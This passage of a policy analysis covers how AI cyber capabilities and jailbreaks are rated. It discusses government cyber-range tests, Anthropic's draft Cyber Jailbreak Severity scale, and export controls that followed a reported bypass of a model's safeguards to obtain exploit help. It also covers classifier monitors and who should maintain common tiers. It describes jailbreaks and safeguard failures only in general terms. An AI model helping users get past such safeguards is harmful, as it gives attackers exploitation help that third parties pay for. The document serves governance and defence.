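DeepSeek V4 Pro's ranking changes more between tests. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's narrow tasks. But on The Last Ones, which tests a long attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a less capable model than Opus 4.5 released two months before it. A shared scale based only on narrow tasks would have overrated DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability to run a long attack.

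### Repeat runs and second testers

AISI and CAISI both report some of the variation between attempts. AISI's charts for The Last Ones show the best and worst runs as well as the average. In the April comparison, however, some older models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to the full 100 million, so their results at the larger budget are less certain.

Published figures from the same tester can also change. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, but its later comparison with GPT-5.5 gave 68.6%. That 4.4-point change was larger than the 2.8-point gap between the two models. GPT-5.5's record on The Last Ones also changed between reports, from two of ten to three of ten. AISI may have added runs or changed the set of tasks.

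There is much less evidence about whether a second tester would get the same result. AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 together, which shows that two governments can use the same range but doesn't provide two independent results. AISI and Irregular both tested GPT-6 Astra, but on different tasks. As of early December 2026, only AISI had reported results for Zero Energy.

AISI would have to share the range for others to replicate the test exactly. A tester who rebuilt it from AISI's description would probably leave out the set-up mistake, so the test would be harder than the one Astra solved.

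## The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, a proposed common rating modelled on CVSS

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, the closest public attempt to bring CVSS-style scoring to AI cyber risk. Anyone can use this scoring rulebook, whereas other testers may never get a copy of AISI's range. The scale rates jailbreaks, which are unusual ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, so it measures failures of those safeguards rather than the model's hacking ability.

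A jailbreak can't release an ability the model doesn't have, so a high CJS level is evidence of a capable model. A low level isn't evidence of a weak one, because OpenAI could rate a model's cyber capability Critical even if researchers had found only low-severity jailbreaks for it. A much weaker model with almost no safeguards could also stay at the bottom of the CJS scale, because attackers would gain nothing from it that they didn't already have.

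### The June 2026 export controls

On 12 June 2026, the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Amazon researchers had allegedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained help finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access worldwide.

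The government feared that this kind of help would threaten national security in the wrong hands. Anthropic considered the case borderline because it involved routine defensive work. It also found that several less capable models, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstrations. The two sides had no common measure of severity, so they could have agreed on all these facts and still disagreed about how serious the failure was.

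Anthropic then trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. According to Resilient Cyber, the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, a result that CAISI independently verified. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The 99% figure measures how well the repair worked, but not how dangerous the original failure had been.

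Quartz reports that Anthropic took the episode as evidence that the industry lacks a consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. The company began drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity partnership. Developers are likely to need such a scale for a long time. Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. If some jailbreaks will always get through, developers have to decide which to deal with first, as software companies do with vulnerabilities.

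### Four axes and five levels

A rater scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what an attacker gains from it, and the other two describe how quickly it could cause serious harm.

| Axis | What the rater judges | What scores high | What scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Help that existing tools already give |
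| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack it works for | A technique that works for many of them | A technique that works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Success on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A technique that is already public | Months of specialist work, or a technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret |

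The rater adds up the four scores to get a provisional level: CJS-0 (None, or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). The names match the CVSS severity bands, but Anthropic intends the steps to be exponential, with each level "several times more serious than the last". A Critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a Low one if "several" means three, or 64 times if it means four.

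On an exponential scale, adding points amounts to multiplying the quantities they represent. A jailbreak that is twice as broad and twice as easy to use as another would be about four times as serious. If the four factors were multiplied, a capability gain of zero would make the result zero, but in a sum the other three scores would still count. This may be why Anthropic ends the scoring at CJS-0 whenever capability gain is zero.

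Raters can use their judgement to raise the provisional level but never to lower it. Suppose a jailbreak works only once, but leads a model to find a critical, previously unknown flaw in software that millions of people use. It scores zero for breadth, so its total may be low, but the rater can raise the level because that one result is dangerous. Anthropic says a rater might also raise the level if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with other unfixed ones.

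### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, which many programs use to record events. The flaw became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's hypothetical, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool or model can. The attacker gains a new capability, so the rater goes on to score the other axes and the jailbreak counts as more severe.

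Now suppose somebody jailbreaks a present-day model with the same result. Every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the level is CJS-0. The model did the same thing both times, but the rating changed because the baseline had changed.

This makes sense for deciding what to do today. A developer has no reason to call in staff at night just because its model can find a flaw that free software also finds. But this approach makes ratings from different dates hard to compare. For example, researchers might jailbreak one company's model in January and another's in October, and get the same expert-level output from both. If anyone can download an equally capable model by October, the first jailbreak might be rated High and the second CJS-0. A chart of the two ratings would suggest that the second company had better safeguards, although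 both had failed in the same way.

That could easily happen within a year. Downloadable models follow closed ones so closely in cyber ability that some capability gains may last only about half a year. If CJS levels fell over time, safeguards might have improved, or attackers might no longer need to get past them.

Discoverability also changes with time. If someone posts a secret technique online, its score on that axis goes from zero to the maximum, even though neither the technique nor the model has changed. A jailbreak's level could therefore rise when it becomes public and fall as other tools become as capable.

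CVSS keeps changes over time out of its base score, but the CJS scale does not separate them. A CJS level therefore means little without the date of the rating and a list of the tools the rater used for comparison.

The moving baseline also departs from the fixed one that Anthropic was using for its models in June 2025. The Frontier Model Forum called the choice of baseline an "open question" at the time and suggested that harmonised industry practices might help. For jailbreaks at least, the CJS draft adopts the kind of moving baseline that Microsoft already used.

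### Where raters could disagree

Some of the problems that make CVSS scorers disagree, such as unclear definitions and missing information, are likely to affect the CJS scale too.

To prevent confusion between two kinds of skill, Anthropic counts hacking skill under capability gain and skill in using language models under ease of weaponization. A jailbreak that helps only expert hackers but works with one simple prompt can therefore score high on both.

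Unreliable output is harder to assign to one axis. Suppose a jailbroken model produces ten candidate exploits, of which one works. If only an expert can tell which one, capability gain should be lower. If an attacker can find it by trying all ten, the unreliability adds effort, which belongs under ease of weaponization. One rater might take points off one axis and another off both.

Breadth is also ambiguous. One technique might find the same type of flaw in a hundred programs, while another finds three types of flaw in one program. Anthropic counts targets, tasks and types of attack, so either technique could be considered broader.

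Capability gain, the most important score, may also be the hardest to get right. A rater has to know what other tools and models can do, which changes with every release. Anthropic could test several models after the June report, but an independent researcher may lack the time or access to do so. Raters could also disagree about whether the baseline includes help that other models give only after being jailbroken.

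Open-weight models make this question more pressing. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that the leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer to 44% of 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16% and the best two below 1%. Attackers can therefore get many prohibited answers without a jailbreak. But those answers may be poor, so the 44% figure doesn't show how much useful help is already available.

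When capability gain is near zero, a small disagreement about it could change the rating by several levels. For example, a public technique might work for many tasks on the first try. One rater thinks it adds nothing to existing tools, so the level is CJS-0. Another thinks it adds a little and gives it the lowest score above zero, so its high scores on the other three axes also count.

The June dispute seems to have been about this boundary. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same work, the draft's rules would probably put the reported jailbreak at CJS-0. Anthropic's own scale would then conveniently support its position. Still, the scale would have given the company and the government a specific question to test, which was whether other available tools could do the same work.

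### What counts as a jailbreak

Raters can only score a jailbreak if they agree that one has happened, and this depends on what each developer tries to block. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as developing ransomware
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other models can already find
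- **Benign use**, such as repairing known flaws

Anthropic intended Fable 5's classifiers to block the first two categories. The classifiers also block much of the third as a safety margin, and sometimes block benign requests by mistake. If a user gets help with penetration testing from Fable 5 anyway, a safeguard has failed, but the same answer from another company's model isn't a failure if that company allows the request. A developer with stricter rules could therefore report more jailbreaks than a permissive one, even if its model gives less dangerous help.

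Developers also define "cyber" differently. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams, though other classifiers may block some of them, whereas Meta's cyber thresholds include both. The two companies might therefore disagree about whether a jailbreak that produces convincing scam messages belongs on a cyber scale.

Oathout and colleagues recommend agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing begins. They also score the request separately from the answer, so a harmful request that gets a useless reply is scored differently from one that gets a dangerous reply. They count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure too, which the CJS scale has no rating for.

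*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes requests along five dimensions, including the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users are likely to make them. Anthropic considers defenders' needs when it decides what to block, but none of the four CJS axes measures them. This is reasonable for a scale of harm, but a developer can't use a CJS level alone to decide whether to fix a jailbreak by blocking more requests, because the fix might take a useful tool away from defenders.

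### Adjusting the result

The final CJS level depends partly on judgement, whereas a formula determines the CVSS score. Two people could give the same four scores and still publish different CJS levels, because one might raise the provisional level. Anthropic doesn't specify who makes this judgement or how far the level can rise.

An open adjustment is better than a hidden one, such as the false answer that one CVSS user gave to force a low score. A CJS rater can openly raise the level and give a reason but can't lower it, so a rater who thinks the total is too high has some incentive to lower one of the four scores instead. The rule against lowering the level therefore does little to stop a rater who wants a low result from the start.

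Anthropic published the draft without any test of whether different raters reach the same level, and nobody appears to have published one since. Such a test is possible, because several people could apply the scale's rules to the same jailbreak. The main obstacle is secrecy, since few people can safely see the details of a serious jailbreak. A study could avoid this problem by using the hypothetical and historical cases in Anthropic's appendix, which include Anthropic's own scores for comparison.

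### Who grades jailbreaks and who settles disputes

A reliable scale could still produce biased ratings if the people who apply it have a stake in the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the CJS initiative but object that developers grade the jailbreaks of their own models, often by rules that outsiders can't see. They add that a jailbreak in the top category at one company might cause little concern at another.

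They argue that developers have reasons to understate severity. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and a written record of a serious failure could help someone who later sues them. The June episode suggests another reason, since the government may restrict a model if a jailbreak looks serious enough.

Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that, despite these working relationships, developers contest the severity of FAR.AI's findings, set their own deadlines for improving safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Their account comes from one side of these disputes and doesn't show how often the developers were wrong.

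When software vendors disagreed with the NVD, they tended to score flaws higher, even though they might seem to share AI developers' interest in low ratings. This doesn't fit the argument very well, but the comparison is only partial. A software flaw is usually one of thousands, and the vendor can often fix it within weeks. A jailbreak that works across many tasks may be harder to fix and more embarrassing, so developers could be under more pressure to rate it low.

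Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rules detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. The CJS draft is a step in that direction. They also want an independent expert to hear appeals against a developer's rating. A developer could override that expert only if its leadership signed off. Published statistics would include the overrides, so a developer that regularly gave low ratings would damage its reputation. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by one standard and inform every affected developer. The CJS draft includes neither an appeals process nor an outside grader.

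Anthropic has dealt with some of the related complaints by setting up a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The programme doesn't pay researchers, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement, and that researchers may report the same jailbreak to other companies and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. A second company could then rate the jailbreak independently, which restrictive agreements can prevent.

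Google, by contrast, has argued that reporting programmes aren't the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Either way, it remains unsettled who should decide how serious a jailbreak is.

### Missing context and rival scales

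Resilient Cyber criticises the draft from the point of view of companies that use AI models. The draft would give a jailbreak the same rating in a customer service chatbot as in a model that controls a company's live systems, where it could do far more damage. CVSS has Environmental metrics for such differences, but the newsletter expects most organisations won't do the extra work, just as many never adjusted their CVSS scores. It also points out that CISA has replaced federal repair rules based on CVSS with rules based on SSVC, which takes an organisation's circumstances into account.

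This is a good objection if companies use CJS levels to decide which of their own systems to protect. It is weaker for the purpose Mitchell (2026) describes in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, helping developers and governments discuss the risk when users get past a model's restrictions. The likely victim is then a third party whom the user attacks, and what matters is how much the model helps.

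The CJS scale has competitors. OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of common security risks, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) that also covers problems such as corrupted training data and misaligned agents. 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, which also cites CVSS as its model, gives jailbreaks a numerical score intended to be repeatable across models, topics and scenarios. If developers chose different scales, readers would have to translate between jailbreak ratings as they now do between capability thresholds.

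The newsletter Resilient Cyber would prefer a body such as OWASP to maintain a single scale, because people will doubt the credibility of companies that own the scale for their own models. Its author is a founding member of AIVSS and acknowledges the bias. The founding members of AIVSS also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the two efforts could still merge.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

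In November 2026, an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, backed the proposal. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Forum had proposed a "CVSS-style rating system". In September, the Forum's *Publications* page listed no document on jailbreak severity.

The headline of Ferreira's article lists the criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. It doesn't mention the discoverability axis, but headlines often shorten lists, so the Forum may have kept it. Dropping it would affect comparability, since a jailbreak's level would no longer rise just because somebody had published the technique. Ratings would still depend on their date, though, because the baseline moves.

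In June 2026, the Forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). Anthropic's draft had already named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as partners, so the Forum's involvement adds Meta and OpenAI. Membership doesn't by itself commit a company to rating its jailbreaks on the scale or publishing the results. Developers outside the Forum, such as xAI and Moonshot, have no such link to the scale.

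The members do have an immediate use for a common scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) describes a channel through which they share information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses in their models. A company that receives a warning about a jailbreak could see from its level how urgent the sender considers it, then test the same technique on its own model. The two companies might assign the technique different levels, even if they apply the rules identically, because their models differ.

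## Who could set and maintain common capability tiers

Someone has to maintain a common scale, because people misread definitions and tests go out of date. FIRST does this for CVSS, which it says it owns and may update "at its sole discretion". It scores only its worked examples and leaves the rest to software vendors, other numbering authorities and the NVD. FIRST therefore has less of a stake in the scores than a company has when it rates its own model against a threshold it wrote.

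### What keeping a scale involves

When version 3.1 of CVSS came out, a leader of the group that maintains it told SecurityWeek that the main goal was "a deterministic and repeatable way to score the severity of vulnerabilities". FIRST tries to achieve this with a specification, a user guide, worked examples, an online calculator and a training course. The evidence that these improve consistency is uneven.

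| Task | Who does it for CVSS | Evidence that it makes scores more consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | FIRST | Raters mostly agree when a question is clear and they have the facts |
| Worked examples | FIRST | Raters who consult the documentation do better, but they may simply be more careful people |
| Training | FIRST | General security education reduces errors; attending FIRST's course made no measurable difference |
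| New versions | FIRST | Not yet known for version 4.0 |
| Correcting scores | The NVD and the numbering authorities | Nobody appears to have measured it |

Clearer definitions have the best support, but rewriting a definition doesn't always make it clear enough. According to the *User Guide* for version 3.1, FIRST rewrote its explanation of Scope to make it clearer and added several examples. In Wunder and colleagues' survey more than a year later, raters still agreed less on Scope than on any other metric. Nobody had run the same survey before the rewrite, so the new text may have helped a little. FIRST removed Scope in version 4.0. A custodian can remove a metric only if it has the authority to change the scale.

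Training is easy to offer, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System SIG* page has a self-paced course for people new to CVSS. But the education that reduced errors in Allodi and colleagues' experiment was a degree course in security, which takes much more time and effort than learning a scale.

Having a way to correct scores may not be enough to get errors fixed quickly. The apparent error in the Webmin flaw's score stayed in one database for about four years. But CVSS is used to score a huge number of flaws. Developers release far fewer frontier models, so a custodian of capability tiers could realistically have someone check every rating.

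### What the rules ask for now

The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both leave developers to define their own tiers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes SB 53 as stating that thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so a single cut-off would apparently be enough. New York and Illinois have also passed laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

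SB 53 could support a common scale because it requires developers to describe how they approach national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If a recognised body published common tiers, developers would have to explain what they had done about them, although the wording that METR quotes doesn't oblige anyone to adopt them.

METR wrote its template from the point of view of an imaginary developer that has to satisfy both the Code and SB 53. It has two cyber tiers:

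| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Carries out damaging attacks by itself, for no more than human experts would cost | Runs sophisticated attacks lasting several days, with expert planning across several systems |
| Test | Solves challenges that take a median expert 8 hours, with 50% reliability | The same for challenges that take 40 hours |
| Protection of the model from theft | Stops most malicious attackers | Stops sophisticated attackers who work for states |
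| Access to advanced cyber abilities | Users must prove their identity | Only highly vetted users, with background checks and limits on use |

These tiers are easier to test than "significant" uplift or a "hardened" target, but they still leave room for disagreement. For example, the description of Tier 1 includes cost, but the test doesn't. Suppose a model solves eight-hour challenges half the time, but each success costs $5,000 in computing and a human expert would charge $1,500. The model passes the test but doesn't fit the description, and the template has no rule for which takes precedence.

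The template also doesn't specify which challenges to use or how many. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours, in six of ten attempts. Although that looks like more than enough for Tier 1, the model's true success rate could be as low as 26% given the number of attempts, and one network isn't a representative set of challenges.

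METR published a version of its template with only the first cyber tier in August 2025 and added the second in November. Since the Code calls for a tier that the developer's models haven't yet reached, a developer using this template would probably need a third tier soon. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, models would go from 8-hour to 40-hour tasks in about 11 months. At AISI's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling, this would take about 19 months.

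METR warns that the Code doesn't prescribe the tiers in its template, that the safeguards may be inadequate, and that the document doesn't represent METR's recommendations. Another developer could define its tiers by the attacker's skill instead of hours of expert work and comply with the Code equally well, but then nobody could match one company's Tier 2 with the other's.

### The unpublished White House framework

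The US government has had a framework for testing frontier models since August 2026. It followed an order that asks companies to give the government previews of powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework is voluntary and tests models' hacking abilities. It could be the closest thing the US has to an official scale of cyber capability, but the White House didn't publish the framework.

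Officials announced on 3 August that the White House's voluntary AI testing framework was ready, but they did not disclose the document, the testing metrics, or when companies would begin to use it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). They also would not say who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them, and the government handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

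Large companies had seen the rules by then, but the preview largely left out open-source developers. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the document published. Stan has a good point about the advantage, since a company that knows the metrics can prepare for the tests and predict its result, while a smaller rival has to guess. Officials may be able to compare the models they test under a secret framework, but outsiders can't check a company's claim that its model did well.

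The framework may also be less voluntary than it sounds. One bill now before Congress would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The paper also reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Without a common scale, the auditors may have to check each developer against thresholds it wrote itself.

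### The proposal for a common hazard scale

The most direct American proposal for shared tiers is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy document hosted on the Washington Sun's website. It says there is "no common measuring stick" for dangerous models and that a handful of developers write their own standards with almost no oversight.

Under the proposal, NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would together set hazard levels for AI. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have required safeguards. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to the models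 and facilities, to check whether the safeguards match each model's risk.

The proposal is based on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories, but neither is a very close match. Inspectors can weigh radioactive material, but they have to infer a model's ability from tests whose results depend on tools, time and luck. Biosafety levels rank the safeguards a laboratory uses, but the difficult part for AI is deciding which models need which safeguards. The proposal gives no definitions, cut-offs or tests for that.

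Testing the levels against real incidents is sensible, and the CVSS committee did something similar when it fitted its formula to real vulnerabilities. But the committee had many vulnerabilities to choose from, while there have been few serious attacks in which investigators can tell how much a model contributed. Six months is also a tight schedule, since AISI and SpecterOps needed five months to build one cyber range.

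### Would the bills in Congress fix tiers?

Three frontier AI bills under consideration in early December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues mention no ready-made scale of cyber capability in any of them.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Federal requirements |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | No binding safety standards |
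| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government-set safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to setting common tiers, because the regulator could write them into the standards. The Act would also let CAISI require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI can't enforce a limit on growth without a way to measure capability, so it would probably have to choose or build a scale even if the law never mentioned one.

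If the verification organisations under the other two bills each interpreted "dangerous" in their own way, their ratings could differ as much as those of the organisations that score software flaws. Regulators would notice these differences only if two organisations sometimes assessed the same model.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have tiered developers' duties by company size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That would spare small companies some paperwork, but it wouldn't help anyone compare models, and a small company can have a very capable one.

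Other proposals are mainly about who should be in charge. In a September letter, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, FAR.AI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked Senate leaders to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards and to make independent audits mandatory (ARI, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell's plan also includes mandatory safety standards, along with continuous independent testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026). Both proposals would take decisions away from developers, but neither requires tiered standards.

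### What industry has offered

The industry has moved closer to common cyber tiers but has not produced any. The Frontier Model Forum began with reports on safety frameworks in general, and its February 2026 report on cyber was the first about a single kind of risk. Frontier Model Forum chapters cover thresholds, capability tests, safeguards and ways to assess the safeguards, so members already have a place to discuss every stage of a rating. So far, members have agreed on which dangers matter most, but not on where High begins. The jailbreak scale that the Forum later backed has common levels, but it rates failures of safeguards.

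In October 2026, OpenAI called for "harmonized frameworks for frontier lab transparency and accountability". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before release and support independent assessments. Harmonised frameworks may not produce common tiers, because two companies could publish the same kinds of information on the same schedule and still define Critical differently. Testing by public institutions before release would improve comparability more if the same institution tested both companies' models under the same conditions.

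### The case for one scale

A common scale would let outsiders audit a company's claims. At present, an auditor who disagrees with a rating has to argue about what the company meant by its own words. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* similarly argues that without common standards, regulators can't set requirements, examiners can't enforce them, and courts are less certain about who is liable.

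Common tiers may not make ratings consistent, but they would make inconsistencies measurable. CVSS has had common definitions for years, and more than half of the flaws with two official scores still have conflicting ones. Because the scores use the same scale, researchers could count the conflicts and find out which metrics caused them, and FIRST could then change those metrics. Nobody can do the same for OpenAI's and Microsoft's ratings, because one company could rate a model High and the other rate it Critical without disagreeing about what it can do.

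One scale would also remove the advantage a company gets from lenient wording. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, but only one company's definition puts its model at High. That company has to delay its release to add safeguards while the other can start selling. The lack of a common scale already affects existing frameworks. For example, OpenAI has to rate a competitor's model on a scale the competitor doesn't use before it can apply its exception for less careful competitors.

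A company could still test leniently, for example by giving a model several attempts at each task and counting any success. A shared scale would therefore need rules for the number of attempts, the tools and the budget, or companies would compete over those instead. Outside testing also helps, since a tester with no model to sell has less reason to choose the easier rule.

### The case against

**Weak tests could stay in use for years.** Cyber tests go out of date quickly. OpenAI retired both tests it had used for High, and Astra solved AISI's hardest range the first time AISI used it. A legislature or committee that wrote such tests into its tiers might need years to replace them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. By then, models could handle tasks about five or 14 times as long, depending on which of AISI's two estimates of the speed of progress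 is used.

The usual answer is to keep the definition and change the tests. METR's template partly follows this approach by describing each ability in words and then giving a measure for it. FIRST can also issue a new version of CVSS without waiting for a new law, and OpenAI argues that AI policy should develop "openly and repeatedly". But an update can change a rating even when the danger stays the same, as when CVSS introduced the Critical band and some flaws moved up from High. Readers would need to know which version of a scale a rating used, and the custodian would have to run old and new tests on some of the same models to see how the results compare.

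**If a single set of tests determined every company's rating, every company would have a reason to game it.** A company could train its model on similar tasks to make it look more capable to security customers. To avoid safeguards, it could instead give the model poor tools and report a low score. Gaming one test would achieve less if there were several scales.

A company that writes its own threshold and chooses its own tests has little need to game them. Keeping tasks private would make it harder to train for a common test, and examiners with full access to the model could rerun the test with better tools if a result looked suspiciously poor. Both remedies need a tester that the company doesn't control, who could also protect the existing scales from gaming.

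**The custodian couldn't publish every test task.** Models can learn the answers to published tasks, and a realistic attack exercise may help attackers. But if the custodian keeps the tasks secret, outsiders can't repeat the test and have to trust the people who ran it, even though a common scale was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

An evaluator can explain a test without publishing every task. AISI described Zero Energy's design, conditions and results, and even its own mistake in setting it up, without releasing the range. Readers could judge what the test meant, and a second trusted body could in principle run it. The White House withheld even the metrics. It may have had security reasons for keeping some of the framework secret, but disclosing what counts as a pass doesn't require disclosing the tasks or their solutions.

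**Developers release their models in different ways.** One offers its model only through its own monitored service, another lets anyone download its model, and a third connects its model to a customer's live systems. Two equally capable models could therefore pose very different risks, and a single list of safeguards wouldn't suit both. Identity checks, for example, are no use for a model that people run on their own computers.

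This objection is stronger against common safeguards than against common tiers. A capability tier could describe only what a model can do and leave out local circumstances, as a CVSS base score does. Developers or regulators could then decide what to require for each way of releasing the model. The hazard-scale proposal would be harder to adapt because it attaches fixed safeguards to each level.

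### Three possible custodians

| Custodian | Main advantages | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Can use secret intelligence about attackers, and a law could give it access to models | Political pressure, secrecy and limited budgets |
| Industry body | Its members know the models well and can update a scale quickly | Its members would rate their own models by it |
| Independent tester | Has practical experience of testing several companies' models | Depends on developers for access, and sometimes for income |

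A government agency has the best claim to authority, but it can run out of capacity, as NIST did when it stopped scoring every new vulnerability. Frontier model tests are fewer than vulnerabilities, but each takes much more work. If the body maintaining the tiers fell behind, it could delay releases or leave models without a rating.

Political independence is a more serious worry. The US testing centre, which now appears to be called CAISSI instead of CAISI, is an independent part of the Commerce Department. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The report doesn't show that anyone changed a test result. But the government that runs the tests can also restrict a model or promote its developer, so officials might want a particular rating. Developers would have reason to suspect this even when the testers had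 been completely fair.

A government tester doesn't automatically have access to models either. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety. The list starts with the need to define harms and acceptable risks, and includes the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. Without statutory powers of access, AISI can put a closed model on a common scale only if the developer lets it test that model.

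An industry body could start sooner because it doesn't need a new law to publish definitions. The Frontier Model Forum already brings together six large developers, but they would be writing the rules for their own products. If the Forum could change the scale at its sole discretion, as FIRST can, it might raise the threshold for Critical just as a member's model was about to reach it. The change might be justified, but the public couldn't tell unless the Forum published its reasons and the effect on earlier ratings. Developers outside the Forum would also have little reason to accept its scale.

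Independent testers have made the most progress on practical tools. Leading AI companies have used Irregular's difficulty scores for some time, and METR has written tiers that a developer could adopt. But a company that pays for tests, or can refuse access to its next model, has some influence over the tester. A tester that owned both the scale and the secret tasks would also be hard to check, even if it was honest.

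These jobs can be split between organisations. For CVSS, FIRST maintains the definitions, others do the scoring, and companies such as VulnCheck publish corrections. This hasn't produced consistent scores, but it has made errors easier to find. An industry body or standards institute could similarly maintain the definitions for AI, while government and private testers rated some of the same models. The arrangement would work much less well if one tester produced every rating, because nobody could measure agreement between testers.

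No American or British custodian could represent every developer. China's own *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of SAC, September 2026) has an appendix of principles for grading AI safety risks. A foreign tester could still rate many Chinese models without their developers' help, since anyone can download them. AISI has already compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models this way. But attackers can download these models as soon as testers can, so the ratings come too late to inform the developers' decisions about release.
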